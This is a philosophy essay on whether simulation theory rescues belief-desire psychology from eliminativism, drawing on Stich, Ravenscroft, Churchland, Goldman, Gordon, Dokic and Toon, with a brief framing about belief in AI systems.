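# If the simulator has no beliefs: eliminativism, simulation theory and the human template for AI minds

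## Folk psychology, eliminativism and the simulation reply

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Eliminativists hold that beliefs and desires do not exist, much as witches do not. Simulation theorists hold that we understand others by using our own mental machinery to model theirs. When they first proposed this in the 1980s, several philosophers thought it left eliminativists with nothing to attack. Whether those philosophers were right depends on what our mental machinery is like. The same question matters for whether AI systems have beliefs, since our idea of belief comes from the human case.

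### Beliefs and desires at work

Suppose Anna gets up and looks through the peep-hole in her front door. Most of us would explain this by saying that she thinks someone is knocking and wants to see who it is. The example is slightly extended from Stich and Ravenscroft's *What is folk psychology?* (1994). This explanation attributes two states to Anna, each with a content. She believes that someone is at the door, and she desires that she find out who. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, a phrase of Bertrand Russell's, or attitudes for short. The attitude and the proposition can vary separately. Anna may believe, hope or fear that the visitor is her landlord, and what she does next will differ accordingly.

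We can use the same two mental states to predict what people will do. Anyone who knew that Anna had heard a knock, and that she never opens the door to strangers, would have expected to find her at the peep-hole. We often make predictions without mentioning mental states. Nearly everybody will say that a motorist approaching a red light will stop, and she does. Stich and Ravenscroft think our ability to predict is more impressive than our ability to explain, because we can usually check a prediction independently but often can't do the same for an explanation.

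We often explain what people do by their beliefs and desires. We might say that Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery, or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If there are no wants or thoughts, both explanations are wrong, and so is every other explanation of that type. Jerry Fodor, a stubborn defender of belief, wrote that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

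### The eliminativist argument

Stich and Ravenscroft find four claims in the writings of eliminativists, who do not always keep them apart:

1. "Belief", "desire" and similar words are terms of a commonsense theory of the mind.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken. Much of what it implies about the states and processes behind our behaviour is false.
3. A mature science of how the mind and brain produce behaviour will not refer to beliefs and desires.
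4. Beliefs and desires do not exist.

The step from the claim that folk psychology is false to the claim that beliefs don't exist is less clear than it looks. Some eliminativists seem to infer the second directly from the first, while others argue that science won't mention beliefs and so there are none. Few argue explicitly for the final step, though it needs an argument because people can hold a bad theory of something that exists. *Eliminative Materialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts light with demons. Physicists discovered that earlier ideas about light were wrong in many ways and concluded that light is electromagnetic radiation. Physicians discovered that the old ideas about possession were wrong and concluded that there are no demons, since nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles one. Eliminativists need to show that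 belief is like demons in this respect.

The opening claim, that we use a theory when we say why Anna went to the door, strikes most people as odd. Wilfrid Sellars made it seem less odd in 1956 with a story he called anthropological science fiction. He imagined ancestors whose language had words only for public things, including behaviour. A genius among them, Jones, notices that people act intelligently even when they say nothing, and proposes that inner episodes rather like silent speech cause what they do. He teaches the others to apply this theory to each other and then to themselves, until they can report their own thoughts without first watching their own behaviour. They would then talk just as we do, and all their talk of thoughts would rest on a theory that could be wrong.

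Parents do not teach children Jones's theory, and could not state it. Cognitive science gave philosophers a way to explain how we could still use it. Cognitive scientists usually explain a skill by supposing that a stored body of rules or principles guides it, often one the skilled person cannot consciously access. English speakers, for example, can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one without being able to state the grammar. On the view now known as theory-theory, we understand people in the same way, by applying a body of information about how minds work, mostly without being aware of it.

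Paul Churchland thought it obvious that folk psychology is a theory, and *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) sets out some of its laws. If x fears that p, then x desires that not-p. If x believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion, distraction and the like, x believes that q. Another law covers Anna: if x desires that p, believes that if q then p, and is able to bring it about that q, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, x brings it about that q. Here p is that Anna knows who is outside, and q is that she looks through the peep-hole. Churchland compares these laws with a law of mechanics: if x has a mass m and is subject to a net force f, then x accelerates at f/m. The mechanical law holds for all numbers m and f and relies on an arithmetical relation between them, while the psychological laws hold for all propositions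 p and q and rely on logical relations between them. Churchland thought the parallel was perfect apart from the kind of abstract object involved.

Churchland thinks theoretical terms generally get their meaning from the laws in which they figure. If "belief" does too, he argues, introspection cannot confirm that we have beliefs. On his account, an introspective report is only a trained habit of applying the theory's concepts to one's own states, so it can be no better than those concepts. Our certainty that our minds contain beliefs may be as badly misplaced as the certainty of people who looked up at night and saw the sphere of the heavens turning.

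### Why the theory might be false, and why it might not

One of Churchland's three complaints against folk psychology was that it leaves too much unexplained, including mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, what sleep is for, how we see depth from two flat retinal images, and how an outfielder catches a fly ball on the run. Learning is the worst case, because if learning consisted of storing and manipulating attitudes, nobody could explain how infants learn to store and manipulate them.

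Folk psychology also has a poor history. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. They now explain only human beings and the higher animals this way, and even there, he thought, we do negligibly better than Sophocles did twenty-five centuries ago. Finally, folk psychology is isolated from the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are growing into one account of what human beings are and how they move, and belief and desire have no place in it and no visible prospect of one. Alchemy must have been similarly isolated while chemists were working out the elements.

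The conclusion he drew was modest. Folk psychology is "a serious candidate for outright elimination", and he insisted on nothing stronger.

Folk psychology's defenders have answers to each complaint. Terence Horgan and James Woodward pointed out that a theory can be incomplete without being false. Nobody ever used Anna's desires to explain her depth perception, so it is hard to see why their failure to explain it should count against using them to explain what she does at the front door. Horgan, Woodward and John Greenwood also denied that folk psychology has stagnated, since it has prompted fruitful research in scientific psychology. Other defenders appeal to experience, which seems to put us in direct touch with our own beliefs. The Churchlands (Paul and his wife Patricia, also a philosopher) respond, as before, that what we seem to find by introspection may reflect the framework we bring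 to it, as it did for people who "saw" demonic spirits.

Functionalists offered a subtler defence of folk psychology's isolation. They define a mental state by its causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states, and regard belief as an abstract kind of organisation that brains, and perhaps other things, can realise. On this view, we should no more expect to find belief among the neurons than to find a word processor in the chemistry of silicon. Churchland replied by imagining a late alchemist who defends the "spirits" of alchemy in the same way. The alchemist says that being ensouled by mercury is just being in a functional state, disposed to reflect light, to liquefy under heat and to combine with other matter. He concludes that chemists can never refute him, because he is describing a level of organisation above theirs. The functionalist defence is weak because it would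 have saved alchemy too. Churchland extended the comparison to artificial intelligence, warning that orchestrating the outward signs of intelligence may be as wrong a way to produce it as orchestrating the outward signs of gold was to produce gold.

This shows that functionalism is not an automatic defence of folk psychology, but it leaves open whether folk psychology is like alchemy. On Churchland's account, the alchemists owed what control they had mostly to lore they picked up as apprentices, and little to the theory of spirits. But he calls our success in explaining and predicting each other remarkable. If that success comes from folk psychology, as theory-theorists say, it is some evidence that folk psychology is roughly true, which makes the comparison with alchemy awkward. Churchland suggested that much of the success comes from selective application and forced interpretation, but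 he did not show this.

### Running one's own mind off-line

The simulation theorists rejected the opening claim, that attitude words belong to a theory. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the new account independently in 1986, and Alvin Goldman took it up in 1989. Davies (1994) remarks that simulation theorists are united by their opposition to theory-theory. They disagree about what the simulator must already know about its own mind, but they share a common core. The clearest description of it comes from two critics, Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, who had to fill in a good deal that the simulation theorists had left sketchy.

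They begin with the example of an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. If she has neither the theory nor a wind tunnel, she can try to imagine how the model would behave, but unless she knows a lot about aircraft, she will only get it right by luck. Anyone who wants to predict a human being, however, already has a working human cognitive system and can use that as the model.

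The system normally works roughly as follows. Perception and inference supply a person with beliefs. Mechanisms that monitor the body produce some desires, such as the desire for a drink. A decision system takes in beliefs and desires, generates sub-goals (go to the kitchen), and decides what to do. It passes the decision to action controllers, which sequence and coordinate the movements.

To simulate somebody, a person first takes their own decision system off-line by disconnecting it from the action controllers, so that its decisions cause no movement. The person then feeds it pretend inputs, which are beliefs and desires that the other has and the simulator lacks, and lets it run as normal. The simulator treats the resulting decision as a forecast of what the other will do. All this may happen unconsciously, with only the forecast coming to mind. The forecast will often be right if the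 other person's decision system resembles the simulator's and the pretend inputs are close to the other's real states.

Gordon's burglar example shows the simplest case of simulation, in which a person predicts his own behaviour. A man wonders what he would do if he believed that there was a burglar in the basement. He takes his decision system off-line and gives it the pretend belief that there is one, while keeping his real knowledge of the house and his real wish not to get hurt. The system produces a decision, say to lock the basement door and ring the police. He doesn't act on it, because it never reaches the action controllers, but he now has a prediction, and he made it without consulting any generalisation about how people react to burglars. To predict what his neighbour would do, he has to change more of the inputs, since the neighbour might own a large dog or think of himself as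 a hero.

To explain behavior, we use the same decision-making system in reverse. When a stranger in a restaurant addresses us in a foreign language, we look for pretend beliefs and desires that would have led our own system to decide to do the same. There are many candidates. He may want to ask something and believe that we speak only that language, or he may want to impress us or make us laugh. We rule out some of these using what we know of him (for example, that he is dour and never jokes), and from the rest we choose those that would come naturally to us.

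Daniel Dennett doubted that simulation could work without a theory. If I make believe that I am a suspension bridge and ask what I shall do when the wind blows, my answer will be only as good as my knowledge of engineering, and the same would seem to hold for make-believe about a person. Goldman (1989), in *Interpretation Psychologized*, replied that simulating a bridge or an economy is theory-driven, because nothing in the simulator's head works like the target, but that one person's simulation of another can be process-driven. If both people start in the same or corresponding states, and the same kind of process carries both forward, they will end in corresponding states, and the simulator need not know how the process works. This requires pretend states to behave like real ones. Goldman thought that they do, because we rely on the same likeness whenever we ask "Suppose I did A, what would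 happen?" and reason from the supposition with our ordinary powers of inference.

Goldman also cited an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told their subjects that Mr Crane and Mr Tees shared a limousine to the airport, got stuck in traffic, and arrived thirty minutes after their two flights were due to leave. Crane's flight had left on time, but Tees's was late and had left only five minutes earlier. When asked who was more upset, 96 per cent said Tees. Goldman found it incredible that people have a tacit theory that delivers this answer, and concluded that they imagined themselves in each man's place. But a theory-theorist can reply that people might simply have picked up the rule that a near miss hurts more than a wide one, so the case is weaker evidence than he supposed. His point about children is harder to answer. They can interpret other people by the age of four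 to six, although nobody has taught them any laws of psychology. If each child worked out the laws alone, it would be surprising that they all arrived at the same ones.

Simulation also seems more economical. Our thinking follows the same rules when we run it off-line to simulate someone else, so a second copy of those rules, stored as laws about people, looks superfluous. Gordon (2025) still makes this argument central to his case in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, where he asks why a system should maintain a general theory of systems like itself when it can use itself as a stand-in.

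### No theory, no false theory

Eliminativists compare belief to phlogiston, which was posited by a theory that turned out to be false. But if people predict and explain each other without a theory, then belief is not the posit of a false theory. Goldman wrote that without a folk theory "an important premise for eliminativism is no longer available", and credited the point to Gordon. Stich and Nichols noted the irony that Gordon and Goldman answer eliminativists with the same kind of argument, denying that the folk theory exists because the claim that we carry it in our heads is radically false. This reply was a large part of what first drew philosophers to simulation theory, since it promised to make the dispute between eliminativists and their opponents baseless.

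The promise depends on simulation theory being true, and Stich and Nichols thought it very implausible on the evidence of the time. Stich also came to think that they had conceded too much. He withdrew the argument in his paper with Ravenscroft, because the generalisations about belief that ordinary people accept could be false whatever mechanism people use to predict behaviour.

Another difficulty is that the account of simulation itself assumes the simulator has beliefs and desires. In Stich and Nichols's description, the decision system "takes your beliefs and desires as input". This is meant to describe how the simulator's own mind works before any simulating begins, and the rest of the account depends on it. The pretend belief about the burglar works by entering the system where a real one would. Goldman defends pretend states on the ground that they resemble genuine beliefs and desires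 closely enough for the same operations to run on both. Even Gordon, who now holds that we interpret others by starting with shared facts about the world (there is a puddle in the path) and attribute beliefs only when something goes wrong, remarks in passing that one's own mental states of course provide the input to planning one's own actions.

Simulation theorists say we understand other people by using our own decision system rather than a theory of beliefs and desires, but they still assume that this system contains beliefs and desires. Churchland thought each of us might be wrong about our own mind as well as other people's, and that introspection would not reveal the mistake. The standard model gives the simulator a belief-desire structure, with separate states for how things are taken to be and how they are wanted to be, which together produce action. It is unclear whether the simulation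 reply survives if the human decision system has no such structure.

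## Whether talk of beliefs can be false if no theory lies behind it

The simulation reply depends on the assumption that if people predict each other without a theory, talk of beliefs cannot be a false theory. Stich and Nichols made this inference in 1992, but Stich withdrew it two years later because he had come to think that "folk psychology" referred to two different things and that simulation theorists had got rid of only one of them.

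### Internal and external folk psychology

Stich and Ravenscroft begin with what ordinary people can do. Besides describing, explaining and predicting one another, we anticipate behaviour without a word. When an umpire throws a star player out of a baseball game, our eyes jump to the hot-tempered manager, who will soon come storming out of the dugout. Finally, we agree to general statements about minds when somebody puts them to us, such as these:

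1. A normal person who is looking at a traffic light as it changes from red to green usually comes to believe that it has changed.
2. A person who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and who comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous.
3. A person sitting at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger desire that conflicts with ordering one, will typically order one.

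The philosopher David Lewis called such statements platitudes. Almost everyone accepts them, and almost everyone knows that almost everyone else does.

Stich and Ravenscroft give two reasons to doubt that we describe, explain and predict people by consulting a mental list of platitudes. There are too many platitudes to store, since anyone who accepts the one about scorpions will accept endless others like it. The list would also be incomplete, because a full account of how we predict people would almost certainly need principles that nobody can state, as a full account of English grammar does. If we do use stored information about minds, it is something other than the platitudes.

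The phrase "folk psychology" can therefore mean the knowledge structure in the head that produces our descriptions and predictions, which Stich and Ravenscroft call the internal reading. On the external reading, it means the platitudes themselves, or a tidier theory from which they follow. A philosopher might write down such a theory even if nobody had ever had it in their head. Linguists face the same choice about grammar. Some want only a theory that entails speakers' judgements about which sentences are grammatical, while Noam Chomsky and others want the rules that speakers actually use.

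Eliminativists say that folk psychology is seriously mistaken. On the internal reading, that claim could fail even if simulation theory is wrong. Fodor once pictured a skill as the work of a little man in the head who looks up a book of instructions. The book for understanding people might contain statements about how minds work, which could be false. But it might contain only instructions for predicting people from what we see of them, and instructions can work well or badly but aren't true or false. Or there might be no book at all, only a network whose stored information doesn't translate into any one set of statements. In either of these last two cases, it would make no sense to call internal folk psychology false. Stich and Ravenscroft add in a footnote that even pure instructions may presuppose claims that could be false, and that eliminativists might attack those. They don't develop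 the point, but it matters for everything that follows because it allows for error where there is no theory.

If simulation theorists are right, we have no stored theory of minds, and internal folk psychology doesn't exist. But they don't deny that people accept the platitudes about the traffic light and the beer. Somebody could still construct a theory that entails those platitudes, and it might be badly wrong. If what happens in drivers when a light changes is nothing like coming to believe something, the first platitude is false, whatever method drivers use to predict each other. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that simulation theory does not refute eliminativism and only requires eliminativists to adopt the external reading.

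Stich credits Ravenscroft with proposing the argument first, says that Gerard O'Brien and Ian Hunt put forward much the same one at about the same time, and mentions a similar argument from Kenneth Taylor.

### Whether the external theory is a real target

Stich and Ravenscroft saw a weakness in the position they had left to eliminativists. Many theories, all about equally simple, might entail the same platitudes. Suppose one of them treats beliefs as sentences stored in the brain, and another treats them as dispositions to act and speak in certain ways. If neuroscientists refuted the first and left the second untouched, it would be unclear whether they had refuted folk psychology. Dennett found it curious that anyone should try to refute folk psychology by showing that Fodor, the leading defender of sentences in the head, is mistaken. A more ambitious external theory is easier to refute,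 but there is less reason to think that it is what ordinary people meant.

In the abstract of *External accounts of folk psychology, eliminativism, and the simulation theory*, Pust (1999) goes further and makes three objections. First, the bare collection of platitudes is either not a possible target for eliminativists or the same target as the theory that systematises it. Second, whether eliminativists can attack that theory depends on "internal" factors. Third, their argument fails after all if simulation theory is correct.

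The objection about the bare collection seems right, but it does little to weaken eliminativism. Any one platitude can be false. However, to show that the traffic-light platitude is false because there are no beliefs, an eliminativist has to say what a belief would have to be, and a list of separate platitudes doesn't specify that. If we take the platitudes to specify jointly what a belief is, we already have a systematising theory, which is a more useful target for eliminativists than the bare collection.

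The point about internal factors is stronger. If beliefs are sentences on one theory and dispositions on another, we can't use the platitudes to choose between the theories, because both imply them. We would have to find out what in people's heads guides their use of the word "belief". Stich and Ravenscroft come close to granting this when they remark that a follower of Lewis might let the internal principles determine what the everyday words mean.

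Simulation theory does not by itself defeat eliminativism. It would if only a stored theory could settle what people mean by "belief". But a man who predicts his neighbour by running his own decision system still has a concept of belief, since he applies the word in some cases and withholds it in others. If that concept sets conditions that a state has to meet, eliminativists can ask whether anything meets them, even if he has no theory in his head. Pust's last objection therefore succeeds only if having the concept without the theory commits people to nothing that could be false, and his abstract gives no reason to think that it does.

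### What eliminativists need

William Ramsey, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminativism, thinks both sides have asked too much of eliminativism. On his account, eliminativists need two claims. The first is that our shared concepts of mental states include requirements that a state must meet to be a state of that sort. The second is that nothing in the world comes close to meeting those requirements. The requirements may come from an explanatory theory, but they needn't. Our concept of a cherub, for example, belongs to no quasi-scientific theory, but that is no reason to think there might be cherubs.

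Anna hears a knock and goes to her front door. If she believes that someone is there, she is in a state that the knock helped to cause, that is about her door, and that combines with her curiosity to bring her to the peep-hole. Most people would accept this description whether they understand Anna by theory or by simulation, and it suggests what belief might require. If nothing in Anna had even roughly these causes, this subject matter and these effects, most of us would have to admit that we were wrong to say that she believed it. Ramsey suggests that simulators could be wrong in this way even about the states that their own decision systems take in.

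His first claim is hard to deny, so the dispute is now about the second, and about how much we require of something before we call it a belief. Terence Horgan, George Graham and others hold that folk psychology is austere, meaning that it commits us to so little that almost anything neuroscientists might find would be compatible with it. They therefore think eliminativism is possible but unlikely. Churchland, by contrast, wrote laws for folk psychology modelled on the laws of mechanics. If beliefs must obey laws like those, it could much more easily turn out that we have none.

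Showing that scientists have no use for the concept of belief is not enough for eliminativists either. "Weed" is a useless category in botany because it groups unrelated plants that gardeners dislike, but weeds exist. In an earlier book, from 1983, Stich argued that psychologists should stop classifying mental states by what they are about, and he noted that more would be needed to show that beliefs don't exist.

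### Whether simulation can supply the concept of belief

Simulation theorists could still resist Ramsey's first claim by saying that when we talk about a person's beliefs, we are describing the world as it looks from that person's position, not any state inside them. Gordon comes closest to this view among simulation theorists, since he denies that people describe an inner state when they say what they themselves believe. In *Mental Simulation and the Reification of Beliefs*, Dokic develops what he thinks is the most convincing form of the view, then argues that it cannot account for our whole concept of belief.

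Dokic starts with make-believe. A child using a banana as a telephone can say, "I am holding a banana, but in the game, I am holding a telephone." The words "in the game" mark what follows as true in an imagined situation, and the child can use them without any idea of a mental state. In the same way, someone who has simulated Pierre can say, "It's raining, but according to Pierre, it's sunny." Dokic calls this the quasi-modal account of belief, because "according to Pierre" works like "possibly" or "necessarily" in logic. The phrase changes how we should understand a sentence without naming a thing. If that were all we meant by saying that Pierre believes it's sunny, we would not be claiming that his belief exists, so an eliminativist who denied that beliefs exist would not be contradicting us.

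Dokic tests the account against a minimal requirement, that anyone who has the concept of belief must be able to make sense of the possibility that one of their own present beliefs is false. "I believe that it's raining, but it's not raining" is an odd thing to say, but it isn't a contradiction, because I could be wrong. "According to me" does not easily capture this possibility. Whenever I am entitled to say that it's raining, I am entitled to say that according to me it's raining, so from where I stand my view of the weather never differs from the actual weather.

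Gordon proposed that I simulate somebody for whom the facts are different and then, from that person's position, simulate myself. The result is something like "It's raining, but according to Pierre it's sunny and I merely take it to be raining." Dokic replies that this shows only that I understand that Pierre thinks me wrong, not that I understand that he might be right. I can also simulate Pierre making a mistake in a calculation and concluding that the square root of 4 is 3, without supposing that it could have been 3. The world I imagine from someone else's position may be impossible. Imagining my later self, who has changed his mind about the rain, doesn't help either, since he is just another person who disagrees with me.

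According to Dokic, simulation can't give us the idea of a belief as something that could stay the same while the facts changed. When I say "My belief that it's raining is true, but it could have been false", I consider one belief in two situations. To do so, I have to treat the belief as a real object, distinct from the rain that makes it true. Dokic calls this the reification of beliefs and thinks it comes from theory. He still gives simulation a large role. If Pierre thinks that it's sunny, I can work out what else he is likely to think by imagining a sunny day and following the connections between the facts, without consulting psychological laws.

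Dokic concludes that the best-known test of whether children understand false belief does not really test this. In the test, by Hans Wimmer and Josef Perner, a boy called Maxi hides a chocolate bar in a blue box and leaves the room, and somebody moves the bar to a red box. Asked where Maxi will look, three-year-olds tend to point to the red box and older children to the blue one. The usual conclusion is that children grasp false belief at about four. But a child can answer correctly just by thinking that according to Maxi the chocolate is in the blue box. On Dokic's view, a real test would have to show whether children understand that one of their own present beliefs might be false.

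Dokic acknowledges a gap in his argument, since a sophisticated simulation theorist might find some way to meet the minimal requirement without positing beliefs, though Dokic has been unable to think of one. His conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because he leaves open whether beliefs are concrete things such as brain states or abstract ones, and suggests that folk psychology may be neutral on the matter. If he is right, ordinary people are committed to the existence of beliefs even if they understand one another mostly by simulation, so they could be mistaken that beliefs exist. But an eliminativist can't prove them mistaken just by showing that nothing in the brain resembles a sentence.

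### Belief as a useful fiction

Mental fictionalists offer another way to protect attitude talk. They hold that people who talk of beliefs are not trying to describe anything inside anyone. In Sellars's myth, a genius named Jones teaches his people to speak of inner thoughts by giving them a theory. Toon retells the myth in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, but his Jones gives them metaphors instead. Jones suggests that they treat one another as if they had notebooks inside them for remembering things and shopping lists for wanting things, and he makes clear that there are no such notebooks or lists.

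Toon compares talk of beliefs to an ordinary figure of speech. If we say that George's money troubles are a heavy burden on him, we pretend that he is carrying something in order to assert something else, for instance that his account is overdrawn and he lies awake worrying about it. Similarly, when we say that Tom believes the train to Exeter leaves at 12.03, we pretend that he has a note of the time inside him in order to assert a range of facts about him, such as that he hurries to the platform at 12.02 and says "12.03" if you ask him when the train goes. If he strolled to the waiting room instead, what we said would be false. Finding no such note in Tom's brain would not refute us, because we never seriously claimed there was one. Toon adds that it is therefore misleading to say simply that fictionalists deny that mental states exist, because they deny that there are inner representations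 but accept that the patterns in Tom's behaviour are real.

Ramsey's main objection is that hardly anyone who attributes a belief seems to be pretending. He imagines a defence lawyer who argues that her client can't have acted on the alleged beliefs and desires, since such states aren't real and never cause behaviour. Most of us would find this absurd, but Ramsey thinks we shouldn't if we had been pretending all along. Fictionalists might say that the pretence is implicit, but he finds it hard to see how people could take part in make-believe without realising it. A commentary on Toon's work, *Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025), offers them some help by treating the pretence as a shared practice that has settled into habits and behaviour. We do use dead metaphors without noticing them. But suppose the prosecutor says that the accused fired because he believed the gun was loaded.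 If that belief is just a pattern in what he does, including the firing, it is hard to see how it could also have made him fire. Toon can explain why it is true that the accused had the belief, but has more trouble explaining how it caused him to fire.

Ramsey also objects that pretending seems to need the very states that fictionalists call fictions, since to treat beliefs as make-believe one must be able to think of them as make-believe. Toon grants that this objection is worse for fictionalists than a similar one is for eliminativists. Critics often say that eliminativists refute themselves, because asserting that there are no beliefs requires believing it. Eliminativists reply that this assumes what they deny, that asserting something involves believing it. Fictionalists can't answer in the same way, because they mention make-believe in stating their own view. So Toon treats pretence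 as a public activity governed by rules, like putting on a play. An actor at the end of a long tour can still be pretending to be a police inspector while thinking about collecting his children from school. Ramsey doubts that an account in terms of behaviour can cover every kind of pretence, or that it can distinguish people who attribute beliefs as a metaphor from people who attribute them literally. The actor example shows that one can pretend without imagining anything at that moment. It is less clear that a whole company could put on a play if none of them had ever imagined anything.

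In an interview with Mölder (2023), *Inner World as a Useful Fiction*, Toon said that his view explains why it is silly to ask whether a belief is on the left or the right side of the skull, just as it is silly to ask which shoulder someone has a chip on. The disadvantage he felt most strongly was that the view relies on a contested theory of language, on which words get their meaning from their use in social practices, without providing independent support for it.

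Fictionalism fits awkwardly with simulation theory. On the standard account, the decision system that I use to predict Tom normally runs on real beliefs and desires. If beliefs are patterns in a person's behaviour, a decision system inside the person could not take them as input. A simulation theorist who adopted Toon's view would have to say what the system runs on instead, and would lose the description of simulation that made the theory attractive. Some fictionalists are not trying to rescue belief. Ted Parent's *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists* offers fictionalism to eliminativists as a way to go on using attitude talk. On his account, a sentence about someone's beliefs is true roughly when it can be deduced from the folk-psychological fiction, much as it is true that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street.

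### How wrong is too wrong?

Stich also provides the other way out. In the 1990s he gave up his earlier sympathy for eliminativism because of a problem with Ramsey's second claim, that nothing comes close to what we mean by "belief". Suppose scientists find that our conception of belief is wrong in many respects. We can then say either that beliefs are not what we thought they were, as we did with light, or that there aren't any, as we did with demons. To choose, we would need to know how wrong our conception can be before the word stops referring to anything. Stich found no agreement on this and doubted that anyone could draw the line in a principled way, partly because people's intuitions about imaginary cases conflict. If there is no such line, the question whether beliefs exist may have no clear answer, however much we learn about the brain.

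Ramsey replies that the argument is just as damaging to people who think beliefs exist, since they too need to distinguish words that refer from words that don't. He adds that if disputed intuitions were enough to discredit a distinction, we would also have to stop distinguishing causes from other things, and persons from other things. Eliminativists can do without an agreed theory of reference as long as some words that people once thought referred to something do not, and few of us will deny this of "demon" or "black bile".

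These replies keep eliminativism possible. Some words clearly refer to nothing, and "belief" might turn out to be one of them. But it might instead be a borderline case, where Stich's problem is real. Patricia Churchland and John Bickle, both sympathetic to eliminativism, point out that scientists have often dropped some of a flawed theory's ideas and kept others in altered form. Something similar could happen to belief. We might find that the knock caused states in Anna that sent her to the door, but that these states had no content as definite as "someone is knocking". It would then be partly a matter of choice whether to say she believed someone was knocking. If nothing in her had even the right causes and effects, it would be fairly clear that she had no such belief.

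## How a simulator could predict others without having beliefs or desires

Simulation theorists say we predict others with a decision system that runs on beliefs and desires. Ramsey's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that the system runs on states of another kind, which we somehow mistake for beliefs and desires. We would then predict each other just as Gordon and Goldman describe, but our conception of the mind would be so wrong that eliminativists would be right. Ramsey admits this is speculative, and he doesn't explain how people so wrong about their own minds could predict each other so well. The conditions under which simulation works make their success less mysterious.

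### When simulation works

Suppose we want to know whether a politician would give a stranger painful electric shocks if somebody in authority told him to. Stich and Nichols point out that we could consult the best theory of such behaviour, or we could run an experiment like Stanley Milgram's on subjects who resemble the politician psychologically. If nearly all of them give the shocks, we can predict that he would too. We don't need to know what goes on inside the subjects, provided that much the same would go on inside him.

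A simulator predicts what another person will do by using herself as a test subject. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies 1994) quotes Goldman's conditions for success, which are only that the two people start in similar states and that similar processes carry them forward. Neither condition mentions beliefs or desires. Stich and Ravenscroft state the conditions in terms of beliefs and desires, but we could replace those words with "whatever states the other's decision system takes in", and the prediction would be just as reliable.

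This gives us an argument:

1. A prediction made by simulation will be right if the two people's decision systems work alike and the pretend inputs match the other person's real ones.
2. Two decision systems can work alike, and their inputs can match, whatever kind of states the inputs are.
3. So simulation can succeed between people whose decision systems do not run on beliefs and desires.
4. Therefore, the success of simulation does not show that either person has beliefs or desires.

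The conclusion is modest, since people who do have beliefs and desires could accept it. Davies observes that a simulation theorist may hold that people predict each other by simulation without going on to make claims about what mental states are. The best objection to the argument is probably that its second premise is false, because nothing could be a decision system unless it weighed beliefs against desires. But Stich and Nichols complain that Gordon and Goldman say very little about how the decision system gets from its inputs to a decision. (Fodor told Stich and Nichols that he thinks it applies a stored theory of rational choice.) As long as simulation theorists leave this open, they can't rule out a decision system that doesn't weigh beliefs against desires.

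People also seem to simulate without pretend beliefs or desires when they predict whether other English speakers will find a sentence grammatical. The psychologist Paul Harris proposed that we read the sentence, ask ourselves whether it sounds right, and assume that others will agree. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues find this quite plausible, although they are extremely sceptical that we predict actions by simulation. They think any component of the mind could in principle run off-line, and that its inputs need not be pretend ones as long as they come from somewhere other than the usual source.

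The grammar case also shows that a simulator can be wrong about herself and still predict others correctly. A woman might think certain sentences sound bad to her because her schoolteachers forbade them, when the cause is a rule of English she has never heard of. She will still predict correctly which sentences her neighbours will reject, because her prediction depends on the rule and not on her explanation of why they sound bad. Nichols and colleagues base a test of simulation on this. If a person predicts something by simulation, what she knows about the subject should make no difference to how accurately she predicts it.

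### A worked example

Suppose that Anna and her neighbour Ben each go to the front door whenever

0.6a + 0.3b − 0.4c > 0.5

where a, b and c are the strengths of three inner states. The state a grows stronger with the loudness of a knock and also with the time since the person last had company. The state b depends on how recently going to the door turned out well, and c combines tiredness with the after-effects of unpleasant visitors. None of these is much like a belief or a desire. We can't call a the belief that someone is at the door, because a lonely week can raise it when nobody has knocked. Nor is it the desire for company, because a loud enough bang raises it in someone who is sick of company.

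Ben hears a knock at Anna's door. He takes his own decision system off-line and, by imagining himself in her place, gets a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25. The sum is 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.65, which is more than 0.5, so he predicts that Anna will go to the door, and she does. Asked why she went, Ben says that she thought someone was there and wanted to see who it was. He would explain his own behavior the same way. His prediction was right because his decision system works like hers, but he explains her action by a belief and a desire, which neither of them has.

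Suppose Anna gives c a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.4. Her sum is 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.3 = 0.45, so she stays in her chair and Ben is wrong. He would also be wrong if their weights were the same but Anna had had a hard day and her c was really 0.75. Her sum would again be 0.45, so Ben couldn't tell which mistake he had made just from seeing her stay in her chair.

Real people can get the inputs to a simulation wrong even when predicting themselves. According to *Simulation Theory*, an encyclopedia article, people who have been given a coffee mug want significantly more money to give it up than other people would accept in place of a mug. When asked beforehand what price they would set, people guess too low. They would be simulating with the same decision system that later sets the price, so if they are simulating, the error must come from the inputs. Nichols, Stich and Alan Leslie thought the situation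 was too simple for people to get the inputs wrong, and took the result as evidence against simulation. But other psychologists have found many cases in which people's present circumstances limit how well they can imagine being in different ones.

One correct prediction does not tell Ben much about Anna. With these inputs, she will go to the door as long as she gives c a weight below 1, so she could weigh it more than twice as heavily as he does and his prediction would still be right. He would learn more by predicting her correctly on both quiet and bad days, and after both loud and soft knocks. Even then, he would learn only that she is like him, not whether either of them has beliefs.

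### Does predicting people well show that they have beliefs?

In the best-known defence of attitudes, Patricia Kitcher, Fodor and Ran Lahav argue that the best explanation of our success in predicting each other is that folk psychology is roughly true and beliefs exist. Churchland agrees that we predict people remarkably well. Eliminativists usually reply that a false theory can look successful, especially to people who are attached to it, because they overlook its failures until somebody offers a better one. People who believed in phlogiston did this, and so did vitalists, who believed that living things contain a special life force. The weakness of the reply is that it discounts a success that seems real.

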